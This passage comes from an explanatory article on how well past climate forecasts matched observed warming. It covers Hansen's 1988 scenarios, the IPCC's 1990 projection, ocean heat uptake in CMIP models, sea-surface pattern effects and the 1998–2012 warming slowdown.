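Scenario B was close on carbon dioxide but wrong on other gases. Hausfather and colleagues name methane and the halocarbons, the family of industrial gases that includes CFCs. RealClimate attributes nearly all of the excess to CFCs. It agrees that Scenario B also had too much methane and nitrous oxide, but finds that this was offset because the scenario left out other human influences that would have added warming.

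CFCs were the standard gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and they also destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Hansen's group designed its scenarios in 1983, four years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. Governments later strengthened the treaty into a near-total phase-out of CFC production, which also removed a large source of future warming. Scenario C, with its drastic cuts, came closest to the actual path of CFCs, but its total forcing was about 40% too low because emissions of the other gases continued.

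Methane was rising quickly when the team wrote the scenarios. Its growth slowed in the 1990s, almost stopped in the early 2000s and resumed after about 2006. Since the 1980s, scientists have also lowered their estimates of how much methane is in the air.

Hansen disagrees that greenhouse gases were the problem. In his 2020 review of the forecast, he put errors in greenhouse gas forcing last among five causes and wrote that the real forcing had turned out almost exactly as in Scenario B. His figure was for "effective" forcing, including the ozone and water vapour that methane produces in the air. Hausfather and colleagues used a simpler measure and compared the scenario with the total forcing from all human influences, including aerosols, so part of the disagreement is about how to count forcing.

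Hansen put aerosols first among the possible causes, because the 1988 model had left them out and their cooling effect had presumably grown since 1958. This omission may explain some of the gap that opened in the early years of the simulation. It is a poor explanation for the years after 1988, when aerosol cooling probably changed little and then weakened.

### Sensitivity or the ocean?

The remaining 13–21% could come from feedbacks that were too strong or from an ocean that took up too little heat. Implied TCR cannot separate the two, but the shortcut formula, T = F/(λ + κ), can do so roughly.

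If the ocean heat uptake efficiency, κ, is 0.7, an ECS of 4.2 °C gives 2.3 °C of warming when carbon dioxide doubles. An ECS of 3.0 °C, the IPCC's current best estimate, gives 1.9 °C. The warming is 22% higher in the first case, so the model's high sensitivity is enough to explain the whole remainder. If the remainder is only 13%, an ECS of about 3.4 °C would remove it. RealClimate suggested 3.6 °C, but it assumed that transient warming scales directly with the ECS, which it acknowledged isn't quite valid.

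If the ocean alone explained the excess projected warming, κ would have to be about 1.0 in the real world, or 0.9 to explain the smaller remainder. The highest value among the 16 coupled models that Gregory and Forster examined was 0.83.

An experiment in the 1990 report also points towards sensitivity. In a simple model described by Bretherton and colleagues, a fourfold change in the ocean's diffusion coefficient, from 0.5 to 2.0 square centimetres per second, altered the warming by about 18% when the ECS was 4.5 °C. Lowering the ECS from 4.5 to 2.5 °C, with the ocean unchanged, cut the projected warming up to 2030 by about 30%, from 2.6 to 1.8 °C. An error in diffusion would have to be very large to make a model like Hansen's 21% too warm.

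Errors in ocean currents are harder to rule out. When Sun and Hansen later coupled one atmosphere model to two different ocean models, the choice of ocean model had a large effect on projected warming. Currents also affect feedbacks. In models with moving oceans, cold water rising around Antarctica keeps the sea ice from shrinking and exposing dark water. The 1988 model's ocean could not adjust its currents in this way, so an ocean error amplified by a feedback may have caused some of the model's excess warming.

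Hansen thought the difference between 4 °C and 3 °C might by itself account for most of the gap between Scenario B and the observations. By the shortcut formula, it is large enough to explain the remainder but not the whole 54%. He also identified an error in the other direction. The model started in 1958 with no energy imbalance, as though the ocean had finished adjusting to all earlier emissions. Leaving out the warming still to come from those emissions may have lowered the simulated temperatures by 0.1–0.2 °C, which would have hidden part of the model's excess warming.

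### The IPCC's 1990 projection

The IPCC's first report gave four scenarios. The best known, Business-as-Usual, assumed few or no limits on emissions. For this scenario, the *Policymakers Summary* projected warming of about 0.3 °C per decade over the next century, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5 °C, and about 1 °C between 1990 and 2025. The other three scenarios assumed increasingly strict controls and gave warming of between 0.1 and 0.2 °C per decade.

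Coupled models took too much computer time to run for every scenario, so the IPCC used an upwelling-diffusion model. Bretherton and colleagues list its settings: a mixed layer 70 metres deep, water below it rising 4 metres a year, and a diffusion coefficient of 0.63 square centimetres per second. They also assumed that the polar water sinking into the deep ocean warmed as much as the rest of the surface.

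This simple ocean gave results close to those of the best model then available. In the 1% experiment, a coupled model built by Ronald Stouffer, Manabe and Bryan reached 58% of its equilibrium warming at the time of doubling. The simple model, with the same ECS of 4 °C, reached 55%.

The IPCC chose an ECS of 2.5 °C for its projection. Most models at the time gave values near 4 °C, but some newer ones with more detailed clouds gave less, and the warming of the previous century also suggested a lower figure. Today's best estimate is 3.0 °C, which lies between the IPCC's value and Hansen's 4.2 °C.

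The projection still warmed about 37% too fast between 1990 and 2017, but its forcing grew by 0.61 watts per square metre per decade, 55% faster than the estimated 0.39. The model thus warmed about 12% too little for its forcing. In the shortcut formula, an ECS of 2.5 °C instead of 3.0 °C would produce almost the same shortfall, 11%. Neither the ocean nor the sensitivity can explain why the projection was too warm.

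The exact size of the forcing error is disputed. Alberto Zaragoza Comendador, a critic of the IPCC's projections, noticed that the 1990 report put the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide at 4 watts per square metre, whereas Hausfather and colleagues used 3.7. In a guest post on Judith Curry's blog and comments beneath it, he argued that this difference alone inflates the apparent overshoot in forcing, which he put at about 43% (Zaragoza Comendador, 2020). On that basis the model warmed only about 4% too little for its forcing, so the IPCC's physics looks better and the forcing remains the cause of the excess warming.

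### Where the extra forcing came from

The Montreal Protocol explains only part of the 1990 error. In the table, the concentrations and halocarbon figures come from Zaragoza Comendador, and the excess forcing for carbon dioxide and methane follows from the formulas in the IPCC's 2001 report.

| Gas | Projected increase from 1990 | Measured increase | Excess forcing (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (to 2018) | 68 parts per million | 54 parts per million | 0.18 |
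| Methane (to 2018) | about 800 parts per billion | about 150 parts per billion | 0.25 |
| CFCs and related gases (to 2017) | about 0.25 W/m² | 0.06 W/m² | 0.19 |

The three errors add up to 0.62 watts per square metre, with CFCs and related gases accounting for a little under a third. The IPCC had also left out ozone in the lower atmosphere, which actually added about 0.07, so the net excess is about 0.55. That is close to the 0.59 that Hausfather and colleagues' figures imply for 1990–2017.

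Emissions were probably a little higher than the IPCC had assumed, so they did not cause the carbon dioxide error. In its Business-as-Usual scenario, the IPCC assumed total emissions of 238 billion tonnes of carbon from 1991 to 2018. Fossil fuels and cement emitted about 218 billion tonnes, and deforestation and other changes in land use almost certainly added more than the remaining 20 billion.

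The mistake was to overestimate how much carbon dioxide would stay in the air. The 1990 projection implied that 61% of emissions would remain there, with the ocean and plants absorbing the rest. The IPCC's estimate for the 1980s was 48%, and the share since 1990 has been similar. The 1990 report warned that carbon-cycle models tended to simulate a larger past increase in carbon dioxide than scientists had observed, but it did not correct the projection for this.

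Zaragoza Comendador attributes the methane error to flawed science too, because the projected growth in methane was five or six times the measured growth. He thinks that gap is too large for a change in human behaviour to explain.

A simple budget suggests that slower growth in emissions could explain a little over half of the IPCC's methane error. Methane lasts about ten years in the air, so under constant emissions its concentration settles at a level proportional to them. In 1990 the concentration was 1,720 parts per billion and rising by 15 a year. If emissions had stayed constant, it would have levelled off at about 1,870. By 2018 it had reached about 1,850, so emissions appear to have grown little. The IPCC had assumed growth of about 30%, which by the same arithmetic gives about 2,230 by 2018, but it projected 2,500. The remaining 270 would have to come from the chemistry, for example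 from assuming that methane would last longer in the air.

Some accounts also cite the collapse of the Soviet Union, which cut energy use across a large industrial region. Skeptical Science's *Add Frame and Stone to the List of Papers Validating IPCC Warming* lists it alongside the Montreal Protocol. The collapse may have slowed emissions in the 1990s, but it cannot explain the carbon dioxide error up to 2018, because total emissions over the whole period were probably higher than projected.

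The IPCC's published range covered none of this. The *Policymakers Summary* explained that the range of 0.2 to 0.5 °C reflected uncertainty about how the climate responds to forcing, but not about the conversion of emissions into concentrations. The IPCC (2007) noted that the 1990 report gave no probability for the range. A reader in 1990 could not have known how likely the real rate was to fall near the bottom of it.

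### Frame and Stone's halfway check

David Frame and Dáithí Stone assessed the 1990 projection in *Nature Climate Change* in 2012. The IPCC's best estimate was 1.1 °C of warming between 1990 and 2030, which would mean 0.55 °C by 2010 if warming were linear. The observed warming by 2010 was 0.35 to 0.39 °C, depending on the dataset.

Frame and Stone then ran a simple energy balance model, similar to the IPCC's, using the measured growth in greenhouse gases instead of the projected growth. Skeptical Science considers this the fairest comparison with the observations, because the IPCC's projection included only greenhouse gases. Frame and Stone also took 587 segments of 21 years from model runs without external forcing, to find out how much temperatures might drift on their own. In 90% of the segments, the temperature changed by less than about 0.19 °C either way.

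The observed warming of 0.39 °C was about twice the 0.19 °C limit, so natural variability alone was very unlikely to have caused it. This is good evidence that the forecast was right about the direction of change, but much weaker evidence that it was right about the amount. The difference between the projected 0.55 °C and the observed 0.39 °C is smaller than 0.19 °C, so 20 years of data could not show whether the projection was too warm or natural variability had temporarily reduced the warming.

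The IPCC's range of 0.7 to 1.5 °C by 2030 implies 0.35 to 0.75 °C by the halfway point, and the observed warming was at the very bottom of that range. Frame and Stone concluded that scientists in 1990 understood the climate "well enough to make credible statements" about changes over a couple of decades, even though the future forcing was very uncertain. They allowed that the forecast might to some extent have been right for the wrong reasons. Some news coverage was less careful. The Conversation's headline, *20 years on climate change projections have come true*, gave no hint of the shortfall. *IPCC plus 20*, in Maclean's, objected that such readings went further than the paper.

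### The 1988 scenarios up to 2025

The observed warming has since moved closer to Scenario B. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives trends from 1984 that can be compared with those in the site's 2018 article. Both use NASA's temperature record.

| Warming, °C per decade | 1984–2017 | 1984–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Scenario A | 0.33 | 0.35 |
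| Scenario B | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Scenario C | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Scenario B warmed 47% too fast over the shorter period and 26% too fast over the longer one. Up to 2017 the observed trend was closer to Scenario C, and it is now slightly closer to Scenario B.

The 26% can't be compared directly with the 54% that Hausfather and colleagues found. Their comparison covered 1988 to 2017 and used five temperature datasets, so the drop from 54% to 26% is partly due to different choices of years and data. The updated figures cover only temperature, so they don't show how much of the narrowing came from faster growth in the real forcing and how much from temporary warmth, such as the El Niño warmth of 2023–2024.

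## Do later models move heat into the deep ocean at the right rate?

On average, later models move heat into the deep ocean at the right rate, to within the accuracy of the measurements, but individual models have large errors. Some mix heat down too fast, some leave the middle depths too cool, and a few do both. These errors may not show up in surface temperatures, because errors in aerosols or feedbacks can offset them. Scientists can now check the models' oceans directly against a global record of ocean heat, which early forecasters lacked.

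### How scientists measure ocean heat

Scientists calculate the change in ocean heat content by multiplying the change in water temperature by the water's heat capacity and adding up the results over the whole ocean. They express the total in zettajoules (10²¹ joules). A gain of 16 zettajoules in a year equals about one watt per square metre over the Earth's surface.

The temperature changes are so small that a minor instrument fault can look like a change in the climate. Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Ocean Heat Content Sets Another Record in 2025*, estimate that the top 2,000 metres gained 23 ± 8 zettajoules in 2025, enough to warm that water by less than a hundredth of a degree.

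Until the 2000s, most readings came from ships. Crews lowered accurate instruments on cables, but the ship had to stop each time. For wider coverage they used bathythermographs, which record temperature against depth, and later an expendable version that trails a thin wire and works from a moving ship. The expendable probe has no pressure sensor, so scientists calculate its depth from the time since it hit the water. If it sinks faster than they assume, they assign the temperature of deeper, usually colder water to a shallower level. The centres that compile the global record now correct for such errors in both kinds of bathythermograph. Corrections can't fill the gaps where ships rarely went, and data from before about 1960 are too sparse for a global total.

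Argo floats solved most of the coverage problem. These robots drift at depth, rise through the top 2,000 metres about every ten days and send their readings by satellite. They have covered nearly the whole ocean since about 2006.

Standard Argo floats don't reach the water below 2,000 metres, which makes up about half of the ocean's volume. Scientists estimate its warming from a few ship surveys repeated years apart. The usual estimate is 1.15 ± 0.57 zettajoules a year since the early 1990s, or about 0.07 watts per square metre. Forster and colleagues assume that this water gained heat at a constant rate from 1971 to 2025, so their record cannot show whether the warming has sped up. Even if the true rate were twice as high, the total would rise by only about 0.07 watts per square metre.

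The top 2,000 metres of the ocean alone gained 23 zettajoules of heat in 2025, or about 1.4 watts per square metre, even though developing La Niña conditions made the sea surface 0.12 °C cooler than in 2024. The average for 2013–2025, 1.12 watts per square metre (range 0.78 to 1.46), is a better guide to the Earth's energy imbalance because single years are noisy. For 2006–2018, Forster and colleagues now calculate 0.87, compared with the 0.79 that the IPCC gave in 2021.

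Satellites provide a partly independent check. They measure the sunlight that reaches the Earth and the radiation that leaves it, but the imbalance is a small difference between two large flows, so scientists use ocean measurements to set its level and satellites to track its changes. Between 2001 and 2025 the imbalance rose by 0.44 ± 0.13 watts per square metre per decade in the satellite record and by 0.30 ± 0.10 in estimates from ocean warming. The ranges overlap, though the satellite estimate is higher. Forster and colleagues warn that this comparison may become harder because agencies are retiring satellites and support for ocean instruments is weakening.

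### The case that models mix too much

Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2011) concluded in *Earth's Energy Imbalance and Implications* that most climate models mixed heat into the deep ocean too efficiently, and so warmed too slowly at the surface. The 1970s models may have erred in the opposite direction by leaving out the deep ocean.

In NASA's coupled model, the surface reached about 40% of its final warming within five years of a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide, but only 60% after a century. Nearly full warming took about a thousand years.

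They had three reasons to think that the real climate responds faster than the model. The model carried chlorofluorocarbons, which enter seawater from the air and serve as a tracer, into the deep Southern Ocean too quickly. It also pushed the thermocline too deep at lower latitudes. Finally, its numerical methods for moving water between grid boxes spread heat too much.

Correcting the model would have taken years, so Hansen and colleagues drew up two faster alternatives by hand, which they described as "based on intuition tempered by evidence". The figures below assume an ECS of 3 °C and their forcing of 4 watts per square metre for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

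| Response | Share of final warming after 100 years | Warming after 100 years | Heat still entering the ocean (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (the NASA model) | 60% | 1.8 °C | 1.6 |
| Intermediate | 75% | 2.3 °C | 1.0 |
| Fast | 90% | 2.7 °C | 0.4 |

With the intermediate response, the surface warms 25% more in a century than in the NASA model, for the same forcing and ECS.

Hansen and colleagues chose between the responses by comparing them with the observed surface warming and the heat the ocean had gained. In the published version, they put the energy imbalance at 0.58 ± 0.15 watts per square metre for 2005–2010 and concluded that the ocean was taking up less heat than most models implied. A smaller flow into the ocean leaves more of the forcing to warm the surface, so the net forcing must also have been smaller to match the observed warming. Because greenhouse gas forcing is well known,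 they attributed the difference to aerosols. They estimated aerosol forcing at −1.6 ± 0.3 watts per square metre, while most models in the IPCC's 2007 report had used about −1.

The evidence about mixing came mainly from one model, so the claim about "most" models is less secure. The estimate of the imbalance also came from a short and unusual period. Solar activity was at a long minimum, and Hansen and colleagues themselves thought that this, along with a delayed effect of the 1991 Pinatubo eruption, had temporarily slowed the ocean's heat gain.

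Later measurements weaken the case further. Dividing the imbalance by the warming since the late nineteenth century gives a rough value for the ocean heat uptake efficiency, κ. An imbalance of 0.58 and a warming of about 0.9 °C give 0.64, slightly below the average of 0.7 in the coupled models discussed earlier. For 2006–2025, Forster and colleagues find an imbalance of 1.04, and their temperatures imply an average warming of 1.10 °C, which gives 0.95, well above the models' average. Even the low end of their range for the imbalance gives 0.75.

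The ocean is unlikely to have started mixing 50% faster within a few years. The ratio also rises when forcing grows quickly, because the surface has not had time to respond, and forcing has grown quickly while aerosol pollution has fallen. The newer figure therefore does not prove that models mix too little, but it removes much of the reason for thinking they generally mix too much.

### Four models that leave the middle depths too cool

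Scientists can also use Argo data to check where the heat goes. Kuhlbrodt, Voldoire and colleagues (2023) did this for two British and two French models in *Historical ocean heat uptake in two pairs of CMIP6 models*. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), modelling centres run the same experiments so that their results can be compared. The IPCC's 2013 report used models from the fifth round, CMIP5, and its 2021 report used models from the sixth, CMIP6.

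The table gives the heat gained between 1991 and 2014, in zettajoules.

| | Top 700 m | 700–2,000 m | Both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKESM1.0 (British) | 172 | 7 | 179 |
| HadGEM3-GC3.1-LL (British) | 171 | 15 | 186 |
| CNRM-ESM2-1 (French) | 119 | 36 | 155 |
| CNRM-CM6-1 (French) | 125 | 26 | 151 |
| Observed | 128 | 77 | 205 |

All four models warmed the layer between 700 and 2,000 metres far too little. The French models simulated less than half of the observed warming and the British models at most a fifth. The observed warming at these depths was strongest in the Atlantic, and the French models underestimated it there in particular.

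The French models came close to the observed heat gain in the top 700 metres, while the British models gained about a third too much. The British models also warmed too fast below 2,000 metres. Their errors at different depths partly cancelled, so their total ocean heat content looked more realistic than that of any single layer.

A model can therefore mix heat too readily into the deepest water and still leave the middle depths too cool. This is one way to reconcile these results with those of Hansen and colleagues, who found from tracer evidence that water in their model moved too quickly into the deep Southern Ocean.

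The four models use the same ocean code, with somewhat different settings for vertical mixing, so Kuhlbrodt and colleagues looked for another reason why their total heat gains differed. They fitted a two-layer model, like the one described earlier, to one British and one French model, then ran both fitted versions with each model's forcing history. In both versions, the deep layer lost heat in the 1960s and 1970s with the British forcing but not with the French. The difference therefore came from the forcing. In the British model, aerosols caused strong cooling until about 1990 and greenhouse gases caused strong warming afterwards.

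Forcing is a less convincing explanation for the cool middle layer, which appeared in all four models. Kuhlbrodt and colleagues could not rule out the mixing settings as the cause, because testing them would have required very long new simulations. Models' oceans also drift, slowly gaining or losing heat even without any forcing. Three of the four drifted by 0.10 to 0.17 watts per square metre, a noticeable fraction of the real imbalance. The team subtracted this drift, and how they did so made little difference to the global totals.

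Four models from two families are a small sample. An analysis of more CMIP6 models for the IPCC's 2021 report also found that models tended to underestimate heat uptake between 700 and 2,000 metres, with a wide spread between models. The CMIP5 average was close to observations for the top 700 metres, but individual models gained between 30 and 280 zettajoules from 1971 to 2005, compared with an observed 100 to 120.

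### How each error affects the surface

The shortcut formula implies that a model's surface warms too slowly if the model sends too much heat down, and too fast if it sends too little. Over a few decades, the depth the heat reaches matters less, as long as it leaves the surface. A shortfall of heat in the middle depths affects surface warming only if the missing heat has stayed near the top, as some of it did in the British models.

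Modellers compare their results with past temperatures while they develop a model, so an error in the ocean may survive because something else makes up for it. Take a greenhouse gas forcing of 3.0 watts per square metre and an observed warming of 0.9 °C. With the shortcut formula, T = F/(λ + κ), these three invented models all match the warming:

| | ECS | κ | Aerosol forcing (W/m²) | Ocean heat uptake (W/m²) | Warming when CO₂ has doubled |
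|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 °C | 0.5 | −1.4 | 0.45 | 2.1 °C |
| Model B | 3.0 °C | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.90 | 1.7 °C |
| Model C | 4.1 °C | 1.0 | −1.3 | 0.90 | 1.9 °C |

Suppose Model A is correct. Model B's ocean then takes up heat twice as efficiently as it should, but weak aerosol cooling compensates for the error. Model C has the same ocean as Model B and compensates mostly through a high ECS. We cannot use the surface record to distinguish the three models, although they predict different amounts of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

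Measuring the ocean's heat gain distinguishes Model A from the other two models, but not B from C, because B and C take up the same amount of heat. To tell B and C apart, scientists would need to know the aerosol forcing, which is the least certain of the forcings.

Across the CMIP5 and CMIP6 models, κ differs by up to a factor of two and tends to be lower in models with a high ECS. A model like C, with a high ECS and very efficient uptake, is therefore less typical than one with a high ECS and inefficient uptake. Both properties make the second kind of model warm quickly, so it would need strong aerosol cooling to match the observed past warming.

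### Testing the models over 140 years

A longer record of the energy imbalance gives a better chance of catching these errors, because aerosol cooling grew quickly after about 1950 and more slowly later. *Time-varying global energy budget since 1880* (Wu, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) extends the record to years before there were enough measurements below the ocean surface.

Their method treats the ocean's interior as a mixture of waters that left the surface at different places and times. If scientists know the mixture at each point, they can calculate how much a past change in surface temperature has warmed that point. The team worked out the mixture from ocean models, adjusted it to fit measurements of dissolved chlorofluorocarbons, and then applied it to the history of sea-surface temperature. The calculation uses no temperature readings from below the surface, so scientists can check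 it against those readings.

Wu and colleagues estimate that the top 2,000 metres gained 265 ± 142 zettajoules between 1956–1965 and 2006–2015. Two estimates from direct measurements are 230 ± 38 and 258 ± 54 zettajoules. All three agree well, although the wide uncertainty makes this an easy test to pass. Wu and colleagues' method also assumes that ocean currents have not changed, which may exaggerate the heat gain since 1980 by about 10%.

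The energy imbalance averaged 0.28 ± 0.16 watts per square metre in 1920–1940 and 0.78 ± 0.27 in 2000–2020. Until about 1980 the imbalance stayed close to the forcing, so most of the added energy went into heating the planet. Since then the forcing has grown much faster than the imbalance, and a larger share of the added energy has escaped to space. In 2000–2020 the imbalance was 38 ± 15% of the forcing.

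Wu and colleagues compared these results with 17 CMIP6 models. For 2000–2020 the models' average imbalance was 0.72, close to the estimated 0.78. In the seven models with enough data, the imbalance was 43% of the forcing, compared with 38% in the real world. Both differences are well within the uncertainty, so the average model does not appear to send far too much or far too little heat into the ocean.

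Wu and colleagues divided the individual models into nine with a weak response to aerosols and eight with a strong one. Eight of the nine weak models matched the estimated imbalance more than 90% of the time between 1880 and 2010, but only two of the eight strong models did. A strong response to aerosols can make a model's ocean warm too little. In the British models that Kuhlbrodt and colleagues studied, the top 700 metres of the ocean hardly warmed between 1970 and 1993, while the same layer of the real ocean did warm.

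The result depends partly on the sea-surface record. Wu and colleagues removed a cold spell in 1900–1920 and halved a warm spell during the Second World War, because both may come from changes in how ships took measurements. Models fitted the imbalance less well without these corrections. The team also cited the better fit as support for the corrections, which makes the argument slightly circular. However, the corrected years come before the rapid growth of aerosols after 1950, so the corrections probably do little to favour weak-aerosol models over strong-aerosol ones.

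Wu and colleagues' finding does not fit well with Hansen's 2011 estimate of strong aerosol cooling. Both groups worked from the energy imbalance, but Wu and colleagues used 140 years of it and Hansen's group used six. Forster and colleagues' recent estimate of aerosol forcing, −0.96, is also weaker than Hansen's −1.6, although part of the difference is due to cleaner air since 2010. On balance, the later evidence favours weaker aerosol cooling than Hansen estimated.

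### Lewis on matching the past with too little forcing

The same kind of compensation may explain why CMIP5 models matched the surface record so well. Hausfather had published a graph in which their average closely followed observed warming from 1970 to 2020. In September 2023, Lewis argued in *Why matching of CMIP5 model-simulated to observed warming* that the match was not evidence of skill.

Lewis compared the forcing in the models with the IPCC's 2021 estimate of the real forcing. Between the first and last decades of the period, and scaled to the full 50 years, the models' forcing rose by 1.76 watts per square metre, while the estimated forcing rose by 2.59, or 1.46 times as much. Other ways of measuring the change gave ratios of 1.39 and 1.51. If the models warmed by the right amount with the weaker forcing, they must have been 1.4 to 1.5 times as responsive as the real climate, and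 would have warmed 40–50% too much with the estimated forcing.

Most of the gap opened after 2007, when the models used a scenario in which aerosols kept cooling the planet more than they did in reality. Lewis also pointed out that modellers had already seen most of the warming when they developed the models, so the earlier part of the match was a hindcast.

The logic is the same as in the analysis of the 1970s forecasts, where a strong response and a weak forcing combined to give the right temperature. The size of the effect in CMIP5 is less certain. Lewis acknowledged that his method for estimating the models' forcing might give values up to 10% too low. He also noted that temperature follows forcing with a delay of a few years, which could lower the bottom of his range by about 10%. Together, these adjustments would reduce 1.4 to about 1.15. His comparison also has no error ranges. He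 told a reader that the source for the models' forcing did not provide any.

The gap in forcing is smaller in newer models than Lewis found. In the seven CMIP6 models for which Wu and colleagues had data, forcing in 2000–2020 averaged 1.71. The IPCC estimate of 2.02 ± 0.82 is about 18% higher, a difference well within the uncertainty.

### Where the sea surface warmed

Even if the models responded too strongly in recent decades, their long-run sensitivity isn't necessarily too high. They may have done so because their oceans warmed in the wrong places. Most models don't reproduce the slow warming of the eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean, which has helped the planet shed heat.

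Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024), in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming*, analysed eight CMIP5 and CMIP6 models. Each model had simulated the recent past several times, with the same forcing but different internal variability. For each simulation they calculated the effective climate sensitivity, which is the ECS that would result if the feedbacks of 1981–2014 lasted indefinitely. Simulations with a value near 2 °C warmed at about the observed rate of 0.18 °C per decade, and those with higher values warmed too fast.

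They also tested whether ocean heat uptake explained the differences in warming rates. A version of the shortcut formula, using each run's own forcing, feedback (λ) and ocean uptake efficiency (κ), accounted for 83% of the variation. When they gave every run the same forcing and κ, differences in λ alone still accounted for 58%. Over these decades, ocean uptake efficiency mattered less than the feedbacks.

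In the next set of simulations, each model's atmosphere ran over the observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice instead of its own simulated ocean. The atmospheric physics stayed the same, so any change in the feedbacks had to come from the pattern of warming. Effective sensitivity averaged 2.1 °C and ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 °C. It was well below the value from the coupled runs in five of the eight models and changed little in the other three, which already had a low ECS.

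From these values, Armour and colleagues estimated that all eight models would have warmed at close to the observed rate if their seas had warmed in the observed pattern. The correction averaged 0.09 °C per decade by one method and 0.05 °C by another, and a two-layer model gave 0.06 °C. These corrections are large compared with the observed trend of 0.18 °C per decade.

Armour and colleagues therefore agree with Lewis that models responded too strongly in recent decades. Lewis infers from this that the models' climate sensitivity is too high, but Armour and colleagues argue that the observed warming is compatible with a wide range of ECS values, because even a very sensitive climate would have warmed slowly while the eastern Pacific and Southern Ocean stayed cool. If they are right, the recent warming rate is weak evidence for or against the sensitive models.

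The disagreement is about whether the pattern came from an extreme phase of natural variability, a response to forcing that the models miss, or both. Armour and colleagues examined two sets of runs with an American model, CESM1, that came closer to the observed pattern. In one, winds at high southern latitudes followed observations. In the other, the modellers added meltwater from Antarctica. Both sets of runs supported the finding that the pattern has slowed warming.

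If the pattern is mainly a natural swing, it will fade and warming will speed up. If Antarctic meltwater is keeping the Southern Ocean cool, warming could stay slow for decades because of a process missing from most models. That process acts through clouds and heat loss to space, so a model could have the right κ and still miss its effect.

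## How much does the verdict depend on the years compared?

Climate scientists have judged the same models too hot and too cool, depending on the years they examined. In 2013 a Canadian team found that the CMIP5 models had warmed about twice as fast as the real world over the previous 20 years. In December 2025 Hausfather compared the same generation of models with newer data and found that the world had warmed faster than in almost all of them over the most recent 18 years. His article was republished as Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*.

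Both results can be right, because a trend is the slope of a best-fit line, and internal variability changes that slope far more over a short period than a long one. Suppose each year's temperature strays from the trend by about 0.1 °C, independently of the year before. The 95% range for the trend is then about ±0.12 °C per decade over 15 years, ±0.04 over 30 years and ±0.02 over 55 years. If the underlying warming is 0.2 °C per decade, a 15-year record could show a trend of 0.08 or 0.32 °C per decade. The real ranges are wider, because warm years tend to follow warm years.

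### The slowdown of 1998–2012

John Fyfe, Nathan Gillett and Francis Zwiers published the Canadian study in *Nature Climate Change*. They used 117 simulations from 37 CMIP5 models and averaged the simulated temperatures only where measurements existed, so that gaps in the record affected the simulated and observed averages equally. Curry (2013) reprinted long extracts from the study in *Overestimated global warming over the past 20 years*.

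| Warming, °C per decade | Observed | Model average |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–2012 | 0.14 ± 0.06 | 0.30 ± 0.02 |
| 1998–2012 | 0.05 ± 0.08 | 0.21 ± 0.03 |

They calculated that chance would produce such a mismatch once in 500 years, or in one 20-year period out of 25. Removing the estimated effects of El Niño and volcanic eruptions did not change the conclusion. In a conference abstract, Fyfe, Gillett and Zwiers (2014) wrote that internal variability was unlikely to explain the difference. Yet the same models reproduced the warming of 1900–2012, according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, which Zwiers directed.

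Starting the comparison in 1998 lowered the observed trend because a very strong El Niño made that year unusually warm. Trends over shorter periods were even less stable. *Briefing Notes on Recent Slowdown in Global Temperature Rise* gives a trend of +0.03 °C per decade for 2001–2010 and −0.04 °C for 2002–2011, so moving the period by one year changed slight warming to slight cooling.

### Why the surface warmed slowly

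Better data removed about half of the gap between modelled and observed warming for 1998–2012. Ships measure slightly warmer sea temperatures than buoys do, so replacing ships with buoys added a false cooling to the record. The record also lacked data from much of the Arctic, which was warming fast. In 2015 a team at NOAA corrected the sea temperatures and found a statistically significant warming trend for 1998–2012, as PCIC's *Possible Artifacts of Data Biases in the Recent Global Surface Warming Hiatus* explains. By 2021 the IPCC put the trend in the newest datasets at 0.12 to 0.14 °C per decade, up from 0.05 in its 2013 report. This reduced the gap with the model average of 0.21 from 0.16 to between 0.07 and 0.09.

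A slow swing in the Pacific probably explains much of the remainder. Stronger trade winds pushed warm surface water west and downwards and drew up cold water in the east, which cooled the surface. *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* (Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of this explanation. Models produce these swings at different times, so averaging many simulations removes them. In ten of 262 simulations, the Pacific happened to enter its cool phase when the real one did, and those ten reproduced the slow warming.

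The IPCC found that the heat had mostly moved within the top 350 metres of the Pacific and Indian Oceans, rather than into the deep ocean, as some people had summed up this explanation. Below 700 metres, extra heat did enter the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean, but researchers have questioned whether this contributed to the slowdown. The ocean as a whole kept gaining heat at a rate consistent with the models. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence that models had the wrong ocean heat uptake efficiency.

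The models' forcing was also slightly too strong. The scenario that the CMIP5 models followed after 2005 assumed no volcanic eruptions and a normal solar cycle, but several moderate eruptions put reflective particles into the stratosphere and the Sun stayed unusually dim around 2009. The IPCC had medium confidence that these differences contributed to the mismatch but low confidence in any estimate of how much. In one model, updating most of the forcings did not significantly change the trend.

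Scientists also disagreed about whether warming had slowed, and much of that disagreement came from the choice of baseline. The NOAA team compared the recent trend with that of 1950–1999 and found no slowdown. Fyfe and colleagues objected that this baseline includes the 1950s to 1970s, when growing aerosol pollution roughly cancelled greenhouse warming, so its warming trend is low. They preferred 1972–2001, when forcing rose steadily, and found that warming in 2001–2014 was significantly slower.

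Their baseline has the opposite bias. They say that internal variability and natural forcing sped up warming between 1972 and 2001. A comparison with those years shows that surface warming slowed, but it exaggerates how far warming fell below the human-caused rate.

Fyfe and colleagues expected a "surge" in warming if the slowdown was natural and the Pacific returned to its warm phase. A major El Niño in 2014–2016 brought three consecutive record-warm years, and the Pacific shifted towards its warm phase. The IPCC concluded with very high confidence that the slowdown had been temporary, and that internal variability and natural forcing had offset part of the human-caused warming.

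### Faster warming since about 2015

Within a decade, scientists were asking instead whether warming had accelerated. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, Foster and Rahmstorf (2026) estimated how strongly three natural influences affect global temperature, and after how many months, then subtracted their effects from five temperature datasets. They measured El Niño by sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific, volcanic eruptions by the haze they leave in the stratosphere, and solar changes by the number of sunspots.

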